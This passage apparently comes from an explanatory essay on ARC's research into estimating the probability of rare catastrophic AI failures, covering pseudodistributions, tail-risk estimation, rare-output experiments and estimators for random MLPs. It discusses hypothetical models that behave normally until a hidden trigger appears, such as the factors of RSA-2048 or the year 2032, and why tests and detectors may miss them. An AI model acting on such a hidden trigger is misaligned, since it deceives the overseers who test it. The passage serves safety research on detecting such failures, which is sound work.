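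The factoring example shows how a pseudodistribution can serve as a pseudo-input. Let p and q each be 2 or 3, and suppose that a model misbehaves when given p and q with pq = 6. The even mixture of (2, 3) and (3, 2) is a valid degree-2 pseudodistribution in which each factor has mean 2.5. A solver can find these averages without finding either factorisation. If the factors of RSA-2048 have 1,024 binary digits each, a degree-2 moment matrix for them has 2,049 rows. In principle, an adversary could therefore present a pseudodistribution over the factors without factoring the number.

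The weakness in the test that makes this possible also causes false alarms. For example, the trigger pq = 5 is impossible because 5 is prime. But an even mixture of (2, 2) and (2, 3) passes at degree 2 because its products, 4 and 6, have a mean of 5, so a harmless model looks dangerous. At degree 4, the equation can be multiplied by itself, and the mixture fails because the mean of (pq − 5)² is 1 instead of 0.

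### Estimating a risk without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, tries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe rather than guarantee that none will occur. Ordinary testing can't do this for rare events. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in n independent trials. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(m + n + 1). After a million trials without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next million uses is about 50%. Rare failures can also become common when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, emphasises this with the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

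The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to calculate the probability from the network's structure. Suppose a detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and each direction is extreme in 1% of cases. If the directions are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20 = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to check by sampling. But if the 20 directions always become extreme together, the probability is 1%.

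The simplest version passes a Gaussian distribution through the network. At each layer it calculates the mean and covariance of the activations, then continues with the Gaussian that matches them. A degree-2 moment matrix contains the same information, but a sum-of-squares proof has to cover every pseudodistribution that its constraints allow, while the Gaussian method uses only one plausible distribution.

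For rare events, a guaranteed bound can be much larger than an estimate that assumes a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the alarm goes off when a quantity y reaches 5, and y has mean 0 and variance 1. If y is Gaussian, the probability of an alarm is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If only the mean and variance are known, the smallest upper bound that can be guaranteed is 1/26, or 3.8%. The proof uses the square (y + 0.2)²/5.2², which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever y ≥ 5. Its mean, 1.04/27.04 = 1/26, is therefore at least the probability of an alarm. The bound is exact if y equals 5 with probability 1/26 and −0.2 otherwise, which makes the Gaussian estimate more than 100,000 times too low. The guarantee is too weak to be useful for a rare catastrophe, and the estimate depends on an assumption that may fail in the cases that matter.

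ARC expects its estimates to supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs. The adversary would propose a distribution of inputs, and training would lower the estimated probability of catastrophe on it. This is not enough for the RSA-2048 trigger, because a random guess at a 1,024-bit factor is right with a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰⁸, and such a small risk would have almost no effect on training.

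### What the experiments have shown

Unlike the other two proposals, this one has been tested directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a given word fragment would be the top choice of a transformer with one to four layers. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the rare probability from its tail, without needing any input that triggers the output. Importance sampling searches for such inputs, then corrects for the search by weighting them, so an input that the search made 1,000 times more likely counts only a thousandth as much. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

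In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its first clear win over sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm tracks the means and covariances of each layer, along with the most important deviations from a Gaussian. For a fixed depth and a layer width of n, it reaches the same accuracy as sampling about n times faster, provided the required accuracy is high enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. For rare events, it sometimes came within 30% of probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, using about as much arithmetic as N samples. That would mean estimating a probability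 of 10⁻⁸ with about as much arithmetic as a million samples.

However, these networks were untrained. Training creates structure in the weights that the algorithm does not track, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

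Depth is a problem even with random weights. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched a public competition with $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, partly because the May method breaks down as networks get deeper. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the second used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). One first-phase contestant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that an estimator based on covariances did worse than plain sampling, and that a refined form of sampling scored 23 times better than that estimator. This is only one entry, but its results fit the known weakness at depth.

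Researchers have meanwhile improved sampling for language models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines samples steered towards unusual outputs and measures probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling can reach. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the event has probability 10⁻⁹, but no single stage is hard to sample. This approach needs a score that rises gradually as the event gets closer. A model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 may show no change until the exact numbers appear.

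The missing specification is also a problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists what ARC's programme still needs, including estimators for trained networks, a way to handle real-world data, and "something to align to". This last item is a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if it is too slow to use in practice. ARC has spent little time on it recently, and its earlier work assumed a catastrophe detector that nobody yet knows how to build.

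Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained networks automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance this will be clear within six to twelve months.
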